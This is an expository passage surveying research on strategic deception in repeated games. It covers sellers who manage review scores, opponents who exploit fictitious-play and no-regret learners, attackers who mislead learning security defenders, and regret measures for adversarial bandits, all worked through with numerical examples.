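A seller may be able to remove a bad review before it expires. Pei (2023), in *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records*, points to sellers who bribe customers to delete reviews or threaten to sue customers who posted them. In his model, an opportunist can erase his latest action for less than it would cost him to supply a good product. Honest sellers never erase anything. Buyers see what is left of the record, but not how much is missing or how long the seller has been trading.

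Pei finds that an opportunist still has a reason to build a long good record, and that once he has one, his payoff from then on is higher than he would get by always being honest. But if sellers stay in the market long enough, an opportunist's total payoff from the start is close to what he would get if nobody trusted him.

For example, suppose a trusted seller earns 100 dollars from an honest sale and 150 from a fraud, and can have a bad review removed for 10. Cheating and removing the review earns him 40 dollars more than an honest sale but leaves his record unchanged. He will be honest only if one more good review adds at least 40 dollars to the value of his future income. If he discounts future income by 1 per cent per sale, that income is worth at most 14,000 dollars. At 40 dollars or more per review, he will build a record of at most about 350 good reviews, so a seller with a longer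 record must be honest.

Honest sellers soon pass 350 reviews, but opportunists who erase their frauds can stay below that number indefinitely. If sellers make 100,000 sales on average, only about 0.35 per cent of honest ones have fewer than 350 reviews at any given time. Even if nine sellers in ten were honest, about 97 per cent of those with short records would then be opportunists, and buyers would have no reason to trust a newcomer. In equilibrium, most opportunists therefore reveal themselves at the start. They are willing to do this only if imitating an honest seller would earn them almost nothing.

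Buyers' welfare hardly changes, because opportunists who expect to trade for a long time rarely supply good products anyway. But honest newcomers suffer, since their early good reviews count for little.

### A score that misses most lies

Many lies go unrecorded even when the seller does nothing to hide them. Hui, Klein and Stahl note in *Learning from Online Ratings* (2024) that buyers are less willing to leave a rating after a bad experience than after a good one. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Arcaklioglu and Eksin examine how this affects a moving-average score.

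In their model, the seller can tell whether each product is good, and he always describes good ones accurately. The public score, r, estimates how often he admits a fault when there is one. It changes in only two cases:

after an admitted fault: new r = (1 − ρ) × r + ρ

after a detected lie: new r = (1 − ρ) × r

Here ρ sets how fast the score moves. If the camera works, or if nobody detects the lie, the score stays the same.

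Suppose the seller lies about a constant share u of his faulty cameras, and a share γ of those lies comes to light. For each faulty camera, the score rises by ρ(1 − r) with probability 1 − u and falls by ρr with probability γu. It settles where the average rise equals the average fall:

(1 − u)(1 − r) = γu × r

which gives

resting score = (1 − u) / (1 − u + γu)

His true honesty rate is 1 − u, so the score is accurate only if every lie is discovered or if he never or always lies. The share of working cameras affects how quickly the score settles, but not the value it settles at.

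| Share of faulty cameras he lies about | True honesty rate | Score if 30% of lies come to light | Score if 5% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 70% | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.69 |

Arcaklioglu and Eksin call the difference between the score and the true rate the *credibility premium*. The premium reaches its maximum of (1 − √γ)/(1 + √γ) when u = 1/(1 + √γ). This maximum is 0.29 with 30 per cent detection and 0.63 with 5 per cent.

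The premium is worth money if buyers take the score at face value. In the main numerical example, 30 per cent of products are good, 30 per cent of lies are discovered, and the share of buyers who buy after a favourable description equals the probability they assign to its being true. A seller who is always honest makes a sale in 30 per cent of rounds. One who always lies also sells in 30 per cent, because his score falls to zero and few buyers believe him.

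A seller who lies about half of his faulty products does better. He describes 65 per cent of all products as good. With a score of 0.77, he persuades 65 per cent of buyers, so he sells in about 42 per cent of rounds.

Buyers who know the detection rate can correct the score by working backwards from the formula:

lying rate = (1 − r) / (1 − r + γr)

For a score of 0.77, this gives 50 per cent instead of the apparent 23. Only 46 per cent of buyers are then persuaded, and he is back to selling in 30 per cent of rounds. Arcaklioglu and Eksin prove that when the score moves slowly, no strategy does better against such buyers than always being honest or always lying, whichever earns more. The seller therefore gains from managing his score only when buyers fail to allow for undetected lies.

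The correction depends on knowing γ. If only 30 per cent of lies come to light but a buyer thinks half do, the buyer would put this seller's lying rate at 38 per cent, and the seller would still sell in about 35 per cent of rounds.

### Why a steady score beats a cycle

Arcaklioglu and Eksin prove that, when the score moves slowly, a seller who alternates between building up a high score through honesty and lowering it with a run of lies earns no more on average than one who holds the score at the best single level.

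To see why, suppose the seller has a faulty camera, and let q be the share of buyers who believe him at his current score. By lying instead of admitting the fault, he gains q sales on average. He also gives up a rise of ρ(1 − r) in his score and risks a fall of ρr if someone detects the lie. Each unit of score he gives up therefore earns him

q / (ρ × (1 − r + γr))

extra sales. This exchange rate depends on his current score, but not on how he reached it or what he plans next. Whatever he gains by running the score down from 0.9 to 0.6, he pays back in lost sales when he rebuilds it. All that remains is a weighted average of what he could have earned by holding each score he passed through, which can't exceed what the best of those scores would earn.

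In the numerical example, a seller does best by holding his score at 0.77, which gives sales in 42.3 per cent of rounds. Holding it at 0.6 gives 40.5 per cent, and holding it at 0.9 gives 39.7 per cent. A seller who is honest until his score reaches 0.9 and then lies about every fault until it falls to 0.6 averages about 41.5 per cent. This is only about 2 per cent fewer sales than at the best level, so even a small advantage from another source could make the cycle worthwhile.

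A seller can keep a steady score and still lie often. One way to hold the score at 0.77 is to lie whenever it is at or above that level and tell the truth whenever it is below. In simulations with ρ at 0.05, a seller who followed this rule from a starting score of 0.1 typically came close to the best level in 35 rounds, compared with 103 for one who lied half the time throughout. The rule's long-run sales were within 0.2 per cent of the best found by a numerical search.

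### When building and exploiting pays

This result is compatible with Liu and Skrzypacz, whose fully rational buyers face a seller who cycles, because the buyers in the two models lack different information. A buyer who knows the detection rate can infer a seller's average lying rate from his score, but a buyer who sees only the last three rounds cannot tell whether a clean record belongs to an honest seller or to an opportunist whose last lie has just dropped out of the record.

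In the three-round example, the opportunist also earns no more from the cycle than he would by lying in every round. If he always lied, 53 per cent of buyers would still buy, and he would average the same 1.07. Opportunists as a group have to keep rebuilding their records because, if none did, a clean record would prove honesty. Buyers would then trust it completely, and any opportunist would gain by earning one.

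With a moving-average score, alternating between honesty and lying can be the better strategy if changing behaviour is costly. Arcaklioglu and Eksin simulated sellers who paid a fee each time they switched between telling the truth and lying about every fault. When the fee was 0.5 per cent of the value of a sale or less, the best strategy still used a single cut-off. At 1 per cent, it was better to let the score move within a band 0.05 wide, and at 2 per cent the band reached 0.10, the widest band they tried. A seller who can lie at random half the time avoids the fee, because he never changes his strategy.

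Cycles can also raise a seller's earnings when demand varies. In another simulation, the value of a sale rose and fell by half over each season. With seasons of 200 rounds, a seller who built up his score before the peak and spent it during the peak earned 5.4 per cent more than with the best fixed cut-off. The gain fell to 1.3 per cent with seasons of 400 rounds and to almost nothing with seasons of 1,000.

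Larger differences in stakes give the seller more to gain by choosing which faults to hide. At the best steady score, a lie about an ordinary camera gains him q sales now and loses him q later, so he is indifferent about which faults he admits. A lie about a Leica worth 250 times as much gains him 250 times as much but lowers his score no further. Suppose half of his faulty cameras are Leicas worth 5,000 dollars and half are box cameras worth 20, and buyers apply the same score to both. If he lies only about the Leicas, his score stays at 0.77, the same as if he lied about a random half of the faulty cameras, but he sells almost twice the value of faulty goods. A mixture of cheap and expensive stock is enough for this, without a long cycle like the con-man's.

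A score that moved in proportion to the stake would remove this advantage, but it would not stop a seller who plans to leave from lying. With ρ at 0.05, a seller who starts with a score of 0.77 and lies about every fault in his last 59 rounds can expect about 30 sales instead of 25.

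## Learners that predict from past play

A learner can also do what would have worked best so far, without considering who she is dealing with. Many learning algorithms choose the next action this way, from a record of past rounds. An opponent who knows or can infer the algorithm can choose his moves to influence her next action.

*On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies learners whose choices depend only on how often the opponent has made each move. Its main example is a learner who best responds to these frequencies, as in fictitious play. This rule is sensible if the opponent draws moves at random from a fixed distribution, but Ahmadi and colleagues have in mind opponents like the pool shark, who plays badly until someone agrees to play him for money.

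### A coin in one of two hands

One of their games amounts to a bet. A man hides a coin in his left or right hand, and a passer-by can bet a dollar on either hand or decline. The man then opens both hands. She wins a dollar from him if she bet on the correct hand and loses a dollar to him if she bet on the wrong one. If she declined, she gets a tiny fraction of a cent and he gets nothing.

Under the rule, she bets on the hand he has used more often and declines when he has used both equally. In the first round, with no record to go on, she bets on the left. He alternates, starting with the right:

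| Round | Past uses of left and right | Her choice | Coin | His gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 0 | Bets left | Right | $1 |
| 2 | 0 and 1 | Bets right | Left | $1 |
| 3 | 1 and 1 | Declines | Right | $0 |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | Bets right | Left | $1 |
| 5 | 2 and 2 | Declines | Right | $0 |
| 6 | 2 and 3 | Bets right | Left | $1 |

Over 100 rounds he earns 51 dollars, the most any sequence can earn, and she never wins a bet. Her record accurately shows that he uses each hand half the time, but it leaves out the order of his moves, just as a seller's totals don't show when he lied.

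Suppose instead that he had to announce a fixed probability of using each hand. If he favoured one hand, she would bet on it and he would lose money on average. If he used both equally, she would decline. His Stackelberg value is therefore zero, while alternating earns him about 50 cents a round.

### The deception bonus

Ahmadi and colleagues define the deception bonus over T rounds as

deception bonus = (most he can earn in T rounds against the learner's rule) − T × (Stackelberg value)

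In the coin game, the bonus over 100 rounds is 51 dollars. Hiding the coin at random doesn't count as deception under this definition. If he announces that he will do this, she can't predict the next round, but she has no false beliefs about it.

There is no bonus in games where one action is best for the learner whatever the opponent does, because she always takes it and he cannot influence her. In other games the bonus has no upper limit. Suppose the man can also pick the passer-by's pocket, but only in a round when she declines to bet. He can use each hand once, wait for her to decline, and take all the money she is carrying. He could not do this by announcing his strategy, because if she were carrying a lot, even a small chance of theft would make her bet instead.

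Ahmadi and colleagues measured the average bonus in randomly generated games with payoffs between −1 and 1, using 500 games for each setting. In zero-sum games, it grew with the number of actions and roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. It was consistently low in general-sum games, where some outcomes suit both players. They suggest that deception tends to help the deceiver in competitive settings but adds little where the players can cooperate.

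That conclusion depends on the learner's rule. In zero-sum games, a learner who relies on the frequencies of past play is unusually easy to exploit, while other simple rules protect the learner well.

### Low regret and a patient opponent

The passer-by loses about 50 cents a round and would have lost nothing by always declining, so her regret is about 50 cents a round, however long the game lasts. A *low-regret* rule is one whose regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game goes on, whatever the opponent does.

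Such a rule has to randomise. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, explains that if a rule always settles on one definite action, an adversary can predict it and make that action the worst one every time. Multiplicative weights avoids this by giving each action a probability that depends on its past payoffs. Hartline gives this limit for a well-tuned version:

regret per round ≤ 2 × (range of payoffs) × √(ln(number of actions) / number of rounds)

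With three actions and a payoff range of 2 dollars, the passer-by's regret over 10,000 rounds would average at most about 4 cents a round.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that in a zero-sum game, the opponent of a low-regret learner cannot average more than his Stackelberg value in the long run. This is because the opponent gains only what the learner loses, and the learner loses little more than she would have with her best fixed action. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) examines how much the opponent can still gain because the learner adjusts slowly. The learner's regret also limits this gain, so it averages almost nothing per round over a long game.

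In other games, low regret is not enough. Deng and colleagues prove this with an example that we can turn into a story about a camera shop. Each week the owner needs repairs done, and a repairer does either careful or careless work. She can use his standard contract, use a contract with insurance against bad work, or go to a rival. The table gives his payoff and then hers:

| | Standard contract | Insured contract | Rival |
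|---|---|---|---|
| Careful work | 0, 0.1 | −2, 0 | −2, −1 |
| Careless work | 0, −1 | 2, 0 | −2, 1 |

The repairer wants her to take the insured contract while he does careless work. But if he announced careless work more than half the time, she would go to the rival. If he announced careful work at least half the time, he would earn at most zero from the insured contract and exactly zero from the standard one, so his Stackelberg value is zero.

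Now suppose she takes whichever option has the best total so far, and he plans for 1,000 weeks. He is careful for 500 weeks and careless for the other 500. Her totals develop like this:

| After week | Standard contract | Insured contract | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 0 | −500 |
| 550 | 0 | 0 | −450 |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 |

She uses the standard contract until about week 550 and then moves to the insured one. By then the repairer has been careless for 50 weeks, and the rival is the better choice. But the rival's total still includes 500 weeks in which going there would have been a mistake, and that total doesn't recover until week 1,000. The repairer earns 2 a week for 450 weeks, which averages 0.9 a week over the full 1,000 weeks.

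The owner's regret is zero. She gained 50 while he was careful, lost it before she switched, and broke even afterwards, so her total was zero. No single option would have earned her more over the 1,000 weeks.

This learner switches abruptly, but the plan works against a much wider class of rules, called *mean-based*. A mean-based rule rarely chooses any action whose total payoff so far is well below another's. Multiplicative weights and several other standard low-regret rules are mean-based. Hartline describes a case, analysed by Braverman and colleagues in 2018, in which a seller can take all of a mean-based buyer's gains from trade.

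An opponent can also do well against low-regret learners by playing the same strategy in every round. Deng and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, he can earn almost his Stackelberg value by playing his Stackelberg strategy. He doesn't have to announce it, because the learner works out her best response from experience. A patient source can get a similar guarantee by imitating an honest type, but only if the learner thinks such a type might exist.

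### Checking each action separately

Swap regret reflects the owner's mistake. In the 450 weeks when she used the insured contract, the repairer was always careless, and the rival would have earned her 1 a week. Her swap regret is therefore 450, even though her ordinary regret is zero.

Deng and colleagues prove that if a learner's swap regret per round shrinks towards zero, no opponent can average more than his Stackelberg value in the long run. The argument runs as follows:

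1. Sort the rounds by the action the learner took. For the shop owner, this gives one group of weeks for each contract and one for the rival.
2. For each group, work out how often the opponent made each of his moves.
3. In every group that contains a substantial share of the rounds, the learner's action must be close to a best response to that mixture of moves. Otherwise, replacing it with a better action would have gained her a lot, and her swap regret would be high.
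4. The opponent therefore earns about as much in each group as if he had announced that mixture and she had best responded to it. By definition, this is at most his Stackelberg value.
5. His average over the whole game is an average over the groups, so it cannot be much above his Stackelberg value either.

The repairer's plan violates the third step. His work was always careless during the weeks of the insured contract, and the best response to careless work was to choose the rival.

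Blum and Mansour's method, which Hartline explains, builds a low-swap-regret learner from ordinary low-regret rules. The learner runs a separate copy of the rule for each action. Each copy gives more weight to rounds in which she was more likely to take that copy's action, and recommends probabilities for her next choice. She then sets her overall probabilities so that her chance of consulting each copy equals her chance of taking that copy's action.

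Suppose there are two actions, A and B. The copy for A recommends A with probability 0.8, and the copy for B recommends A with probability 0.3. She consults the copy for A with probability 0.6, because the probability that she receives a recommendation of A is then also 0.6 (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6).

If the shop owner learned this way, moving to the insured contract would switch her to a copy with almost no record of the repairer's careful work. That copy would soon recommend the rival, and the repairer's plan would fail.

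A learner with only two actions gets this protection from low regret alone. She could change her past choices in three ways: always taking A, always taking B, or exchanging the two. The gain from exchanging them is the sum of the other two gains, so if both of those are small, her swap regret is small too. But she does need low regret. If the passer-by in the coin game had to bet every time, and bet on the left whenever the counts were equal, the man would win every round by alternating.

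Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) prove the converse in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*. They show that for any learner without low swap regret, there is a game in which an opponent can exploit her. If a sequence of payoffs leaves her with a swap regret of R, she could have gained R by following some list of replacements for her actions. They construct a game in which the opponent's moves produce exactly those payoffs, and in each round he earns half of what she would have gained from the list.

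If the opponent makes the moves in order, he earns R/2 in total, where R is the learner's swap regret. If he announces a fixed strategy instead, the learner best responds, so no replacement can help her and he earns at most zero. For a learner with a swap regret of 450, there is therefore a game in which an opponent could earn 225 more than his Stackelberg value. This opponent's payoffs are tailored to the learner's mistakes, though, and a real opponent may not gain from those mistakes.

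The protection can also take a very long time to take effect. Hartline gives an example in which the opponent gains far more from the learner's mistakes than she loses. Suppose a seller earns a dollar whenever the learner buys from him, and she would save a cent by going elsewhere. His Stackelberg value is zero, because she goes elsewhere if she knows the prices. But mistakes that cost her an average of half a cent a round can earn him 50 cents a round.

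To hold him to 10 cents a round, she needs a swap regret of at most a tenth of a cent. Hartline's limit for swap regret is

2 × (range of payoffs) × √(k × ln k / number of rounds)

where k is the number of actions. If she has to allow for payoffs that range over a dollar, this guarantees a tenth of a cent only after about 5.5 million rounds. She may learn faster than the limit suggests, and the delay costs her little, but it is worth a lot to him.

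### Private information and several moves

Low swap regret protects a learner who takes one action per round and has no private information. In a *Bayesian game*, she may learn something before each round that the opponent doesn't know. For example, a collector may buy for herself on some days and for a client on others. In an *extensive-form game*, such as poker or bargaining, the players make several moves in sequence.

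Mansour and colleagues show that if the collector runs one low-swap-regret learner for her own purchases and another for the client's, an opponent in some games can still earn more than his Stackelberg value. The excess grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

Part of the difficulty is that her choice is now a plan covering both kinds of day, and the same behaviour can fit different plans. If she bids high half the time on each kind of day, she might be alternating between "always high" and "always low", or between "high only for myself" and "high only for the client". Swap regret measures how much she could have gained by replacing one plan with another, so it depends on which plans we take her to be using.

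Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025) resolve this in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* with a measure they call *profile swap regret*. They take the average record of how the two players' behaviour coincided and consider every way to divide it into groups in which each player follows a fixed strategy. For each division, they add up what the learner could have gained by best responding within each group. Profile swap regret is the smallest total.

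They prove that keeping this measure low is necessary and sufficient to hold the opponent to his Stackelberg value in Bayesian and extensive-form games, provided the learner sees his moves. If she sees only what each of her actions would have earned, she has to meet a stricter condition. They also give an efficient algorithm that limits the opponent's total gain above the Stackelberg value to a multiple of √(d × T), where d is the dimension of the game and T is its length. With d fixed, making the game 100 times as long raises this limit only about 10 times.

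The algorithm can keep profile swap regret low even though measuring it exactly from a record of play is *NP-hard*. This means no method can measure it exactly and quickly in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

### What the cap leaves the learner

A learner can hold an opponent to his Stackelberg value and still gain little. The seller described earlier earns 1 from an accurate sale and 2 from a fraud. If he is accurate 51 per cent of the time, a buyer with low swap regret learns to buy from him every time, and he earns close to his Stackelberg value. She gains an average of only 0.02 per sale, and he cheats her in nearly half of the sales.

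She could do better with a rule that has high regret. Suppose she buys until the first fraud and then never buys from him again, and he knows this. In a long series of sales, he does best to be honest until the last one, so both of them average about 1 per sale. The rule has high regret because, if he cheated early and then went back to being accurate 51 per cent of the time, she would miss out on 0.02 per sale for the rest of the game. A low-regret learner would start buying again, so he can cheat her without losing her as a buyer. The drawback of the high-regret rule is that she would also stop buying for good after an honest mistake.

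In *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2025) ask which algorithm a learner should choose if her opponent will know it and respond in his own best interest. She knows her own payoffs but has only a list of what his might be, with a probability for each. They show how to compute the best low-regret algorithm efficiently. Without the low-regret condition, their method for maximising her average payoff is efficient only if the game or the list is small. They also cite earlier work showing that, for some learners' payoffs, another algorithm does at least as well as multiplicative weights against every opponent and better against some.

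### False answers to a learning defender

A learner may try to discover her opponent's payoffs by experiment. Researchers have designed algorithms that do this for security patrols. The defender commits to one patrol plan after another, sees which target the attacker chooses each time, and infers the attacker's payoffs. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) shows that the attacker can mislead a defender who uses these algorithms by responding as if he had different payoffs.

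Their example has two targets and one guard. Suppose rangers can patrol either the elephants or the antelope each day. A poacher earns 3 from the elephants, 1 from the antelope, and nothing if he meets the patrol. The rangers lose 1 if he poaches from either herd. He knows how often they patrol each herd, but not where they will be on a given day.

If the rangers knew the poacher's payoffs, they would patrol the elephants three days in four. He would then earn 0.75 on average from attacking either herd. Gan and colleagues assume that an indifferent attacker makes the choice the defender prefers, so he would attack the elephants, and the rangers would lose 0.25 on average.

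Now suppose the rangers are still learning, and the poacher pretends that the elephants are worth only 1 to him, the same as the antelope. When the rangers try patrolling the elephants 60 per cent of the time, he would earn 1.2 from the elephants and 0.6 from the antelope, but he chooses the antelope. The rangers conclude that he values both herds equally and divide their time evenly. He then goes for the elephants and earns 1.5, twice as much as before, while the rangers' loss doubles to 0.5. He gave up 0.6 by choosing the antelope, and he recovers it in a day. The rangers can't tell that anything is wrong, because a poacher who valued both herds equally might well choose the elephants when patrols are evenly divided.

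In effect, he has pretended that the game is zero-sum, with his gain always equal to their loss. No other pretence would earn him more. The rangers can limit their average loss to 0.5 by dividing their time evenly, whatever he does, so they will never settle on a plan that they expect to be worse. The herd he attacks must therefore have a patrol at least half the time, and he can earn at most 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 from the elephants.

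Gan and colleagues prove this for any number of targets. A defender always has a *maximin* strategy, the one with the best guaranteed result, which can be worked out without learning anything about the attacker. Whatever the attacker feigns, the target he attacks will have at least as much protection as this guarantee requires. By misleading the defender into the maximin strategy, he reduces every target to that level and can attack the one he really prefers. If the maximin strategy protects every target some of the time and none all of the time, he can do this by feigning a zero-sum game.

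The proposed countermeasure is for the defender to commit to a *policy*, which specifies in advance her response to each set of payoffs she might infer. For example, the rangers could decide that if the poacher seems to value both herds equally, they will patrol the elephants 50 per cent of the time and the antelope 49 per cent. A poacher who really valued them equally would then choose the antelope. One who is only pretending must do the same to keep up the pretence, and he earns 0.51, less than the 0.75 he would get by responding truthfully.

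Gan and colleagues judge a policy by comparing the defender's payoff with what she would have received from a truthful attacker, taking the worst case over all possible types. For a finite list of types, they give an efficient algorithm that finds the best policy and makes truthful responses optimal for every type. If the list is infinite or unknown, they suggest choosing at random among the targets the attacker claims to find equally attractive, then adjusting the protection very slightly to steer him to the chosen one. He then can't count on being steered to the target he actually prefers.

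In tests on random games, a defender who ignored manipulation lost little unless the list of types included one with zero-sum payoffs. In that case the loss was large, and the best policy recovered much of it.

These results assume that the attacker keeps up his pretence after the defender has settled on a plan. Under the 50 and 49 per cent plan, a poacher who dropped the pretence and went for the elephants would earn 1.5 a day until the rangers reacted.

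### The cost of planning the best deception

The poacher can find his best lie without much calculation, but the best sequence of moves against a learning algorithm can be much harder to find, because a move that loses money now may be worthwhile for its effect on later rounds. In one game that Ahmadi and colleagues describe, an opponent who always takes the best immediate payoff earns 1 per round. If he makes a worthless move in every other round, he earns a payoff that can be arbitrarily large in the remaining rounds.

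For learners who count past moves, Ahmadi and colleagues solve the problem with dynamic programming, the method behind the Bellman equation. The state is the number of times he has made each move:

V(counts) = the largest, over his possible latest moves, of V(counts before that move) + payoff from that move

The order of his earlier moves doesn't affect her next choice, so he needs to remember only the best way of reaching each set of counts. In the coin game, 1,000 rounds give about 500,000 sets of counts, which a laptop can handle easily. With ten possible moves instead of two, there would be about 3 × 10²³ sets.

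If the learner remembers only the last m rounds, the state has to include their order, because she will forget the oldest one next. The number of states therefore grows exponentially with m. But if the opponent's payoffs are never negative, he can get at least half of the maximum with a simpler plan. He divides the game into blocks of m rounds. The best plan must earn at least half of its total in either the odd or the even blocks, so he plays for payoff in those and uses each of the others to prepare her memory for the next block.

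If such a learner has a short memory, her opponent can play a long game nearly optimally by repeating a short cycle of moves. With two possible moves and a memory of three rounds, the cycle needs at most eight rounds. Against a learner who never forgets, there may be no useful short cycle. In one game with five possible moves, the opponent needs 12,901 rounds to bring her totals into the exact balance that lets him collect a large prize.

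Ahmadi and colleagues also prove that it is NP-hard to find a plan that earns even a fixed fraction of the maximum payoff against a learner who follows past frequencies without forgetting, including in zero-sum games. A fast method for finding such a plan would also solve 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each of n variables satisfies a list of conditions. In the game they construct, the learner's opponent sets one variable with each of his first n moves, and he can collect a huge payoff in the next round only if his choices satisfy every condition.

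Low-regret learners are also hard to plan against. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) proves that, unless P = NP, no fast method can always come close to the best plan against a learner that uses multiplicative weights, even when the learner adjusts very slowly. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) extend this result to a broad class of mean-based rules. In the games they construct, any fast method falls short of the best sequence by at least a fixed amount per round, even if the opponent can randomise.

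In zero-sum games, by contrast, they show that planning against a low-regret learner is easy. In each round, the opponent best responds to the learner's current probabilities. This earns him at least the value of the game, and her regret limits how much more any plan could earn. This result is consistent with the zero-sum result of Ahmadi and colleagues because their learner does not have low regret.

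These hardness results give a learner little security in practice. They rule out only a fast method that is nearly optimal in every game, including the worst cases, which have many actions and carefully chosen payoffs. The repairer's plan needed only two stages, and an opponent may be satisfied with a profit well below the maximum.

The opponent also does not always need to know the learner's exact rule. If he knows that it is one of a short list of rules with limited memory, he can try the best build-and-exploit sequence for each and favour whichever earns the most. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that this earns him about half of the maximum in a long game, provided he has a neutral move that lets him clear her memory.

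An opponent who doesn't know the learner's payoffs has a harder task, because he has to discover them through play. According to *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025), he may need an exponential number of rounds to approach his Stackelberg value against a mean-based learner that forgets slowly. He can find it sooner against learners that forget quickly, because their responses soon reflect his current play.

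## Malicious experts and adversarial bandits

The camera shop owner could see at the end of each week how all three of her options would have turned out, but other learners see less. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of an investor who follows one financial expert each day. In *prediction with expert advice*, she hears every expert's advice and can work out afterwards how much following each one would have cost her. If she has to buy the advice and pays only one expert a day, she never finds out how the others would have done. This is a *bandit* problem, named after the slot machine, which shows a gambler only the result of his own pull.

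Both problems have an *adversarial* version, in which the losses can be any sequence of numbers from 0 to 1. The learner doesn't need a list of types or an estimate of anyone's error rate, because her guarantee has to hold for the worst possible losses. With k experts and T rounds, the lowest regret she can guarantee grows like √(T × ln k) if she sees every expert's loss, and like √(T × k) if she sees only the loss of the expert she followed. For 100 experts, that is roughly 2 × √T compared with 10 × √T.

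### Exp3

Auer and colleagues published the standard algorithm for adversarial bandits, Exp3, in 2002. It adapts multiplicative weights to a learner who sees one loss per round:

1. Give every source a weight of 1.
2. Choose a source at random. Usually the chances are in proportion to the weights, but in a small share of rounds they are equal, so that no source disappears from view.
3. Observe the loss from the chosen source and divide it by the probability of having chosen that source. The result is its estimated loss for the round. The estimate for every other source is zero.
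4. Multiply the chosen source's weight by e^(−η × estimated loss), and return to step 2.

The division in step 3 makes up for the rounds that the learner doesn't see. Suppose a collector follows an appraiser with probability 0.2, and following his advice gives her a loss of 0.5. She records an estimated loss of 2.5, but only in one round out of five, so the estimates average 0.5. With η at 0.1, each of these estimated losses lowers his weight by 22 per cent.

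According to Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, a well-tuned version of Exp3 has a regret of at most

√(7 × T × k × ln k)

With two sources and 10,000 rounds, this is about 312, or 0.03 per round.

### What ordinary regret leaves out

This limit holds even if an opponent sets each round's losses after seeing all the learner's earlier choices. But regret compares her choices with alternatives under the same losses, and an opponent who reacts to her would have set different losses if she had chosen differently. Arora and colleagues describe the comparison as one in which she secretly makes other choices while the opponent reacts to the ones she actually made.

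Suppose a buyer visits one of two dealers each week, and the dealers talk to each other. If she goes to the left-hand dealer in the first week, both sell her broken cameras from the second week on. If she goes to the right-hand dealer in the first week, both always sell her good ones. After the first week her choice of dealer makes no difference, so her ordinary regret is zero in either case. But if she tosses a coin in the first week, she can expect 499.5 broken cameras over 1,000 weeks, while she would get none by always going to the right-hand dealer.

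Policy regret counts this loss. It is

(her total loss) − (the lowest total loss from always choosing one option, given how the opponent would have responded to that)

In the example, her policy regret is 499.5 on average, and it grows every week. Arora and colleagues prove that no learner can avoid such growth against every opponent. Any learner has some option that she picks first with positive probability, and some opponent will punish her forever if she does. She can't learn to avoid the punishment, because she makes her first choice only once. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) gives a similar construction for games in which the players' situation changes as they act.

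Ordinary regret can even favour bad choices. Suppose choosing one option provokes the opponent into giving every option the maximum loss in the next round. A learner who keeps choosing it has almost no regret, since no other option would have done better against those losses.

Arora and colleagues also describe an attack on Exp3 in which the opponent runs his own copy of the algorithm and sets the loss from each source equal to the probability that Exp3 will choose it. In the dealer example, each of the two dealers cheats more often the more the buyer trusts him. Her trust drifts towards an even split, where she loses about 0.5 per round, or some 5,000 over 10,000 rounds. Her ordinary regret is small because the other dealer is just as bad. If she had gone to the same dealer every time, her losses there would have lowered his weight in the opponent's copy, and he would have cheated her less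 and less.

### Opponents with limited memory

The dealers in the first example never forget. Arora and colleagues show that a learner can keep policy regret low against an opponent with a memory of m, meaning that the loss depends only on her current choice and her last m choices. She divides the game into batches of τ rounds, makes a single choice for each batch, and gives Exp3 or another bandit algorithm only the average loss over the batch. After the first m rounds of a batch, the opponent can no longer remember anything else, so he behaves as he would if she had always made that choice. If τ is larger than m, her policy regret is at most

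τ × R(T/τ) + T × m/τ + τ

Here R(T/τ) is the algorithm's ordinary regret bound over T/τ rounds, one per batch. The middle term accounts for the m rounds at the start of each batch in which the opponent is still reacting to older choices, and the last term for any rounds left over after the last full batch.

With two sources, a million rounds and an opponent that remembers one round, batches of 47 rounds limit policy regret to about 0.043 per round. If the opponent remembers ten rounds, the limit with the same batches rises to 0.23. A learner who knew this could lower the limit to about 0.09 by using batches of 345 rounds.

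For Exp3, the bound on total regret grows like T^(2/3) instead of √T. Dekel and colleagues prove that no bandit algorithm can do much better in general, even if the opponent can only penalize the learner for switching options. In their construction, the losses from all the options rise and fall together, and one option is always slightly better than the rest. A learner who stays with one option can't tell whether its loss is low because the option is good or because all losses are low in that round. She has to switch to find out, and each switch adds 1 to her loss.

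*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) instead lets the opponent remember everything but limits the total size of his reactions to an amount that grows like √T. This rules out the two dealers, who react to a single choice with a loss of 1 in every later round.

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) considers an opponent with limited memory who follows a fixed rule and responds similarly to similar strategies. The learner can work out this rule from experience. She picks the most promising strategy consistent with her data and keeps to it until the data contradict her model or a time limit runs out. The time limit doubles after each change, so she rarely incurs the loss from switching. Her policy regret grows only like √T, which Arora proves is the best possible rate. This is compatible with the T^(2/3) result because the losses in that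 construction drift instead of following a fixed rule she could learn.

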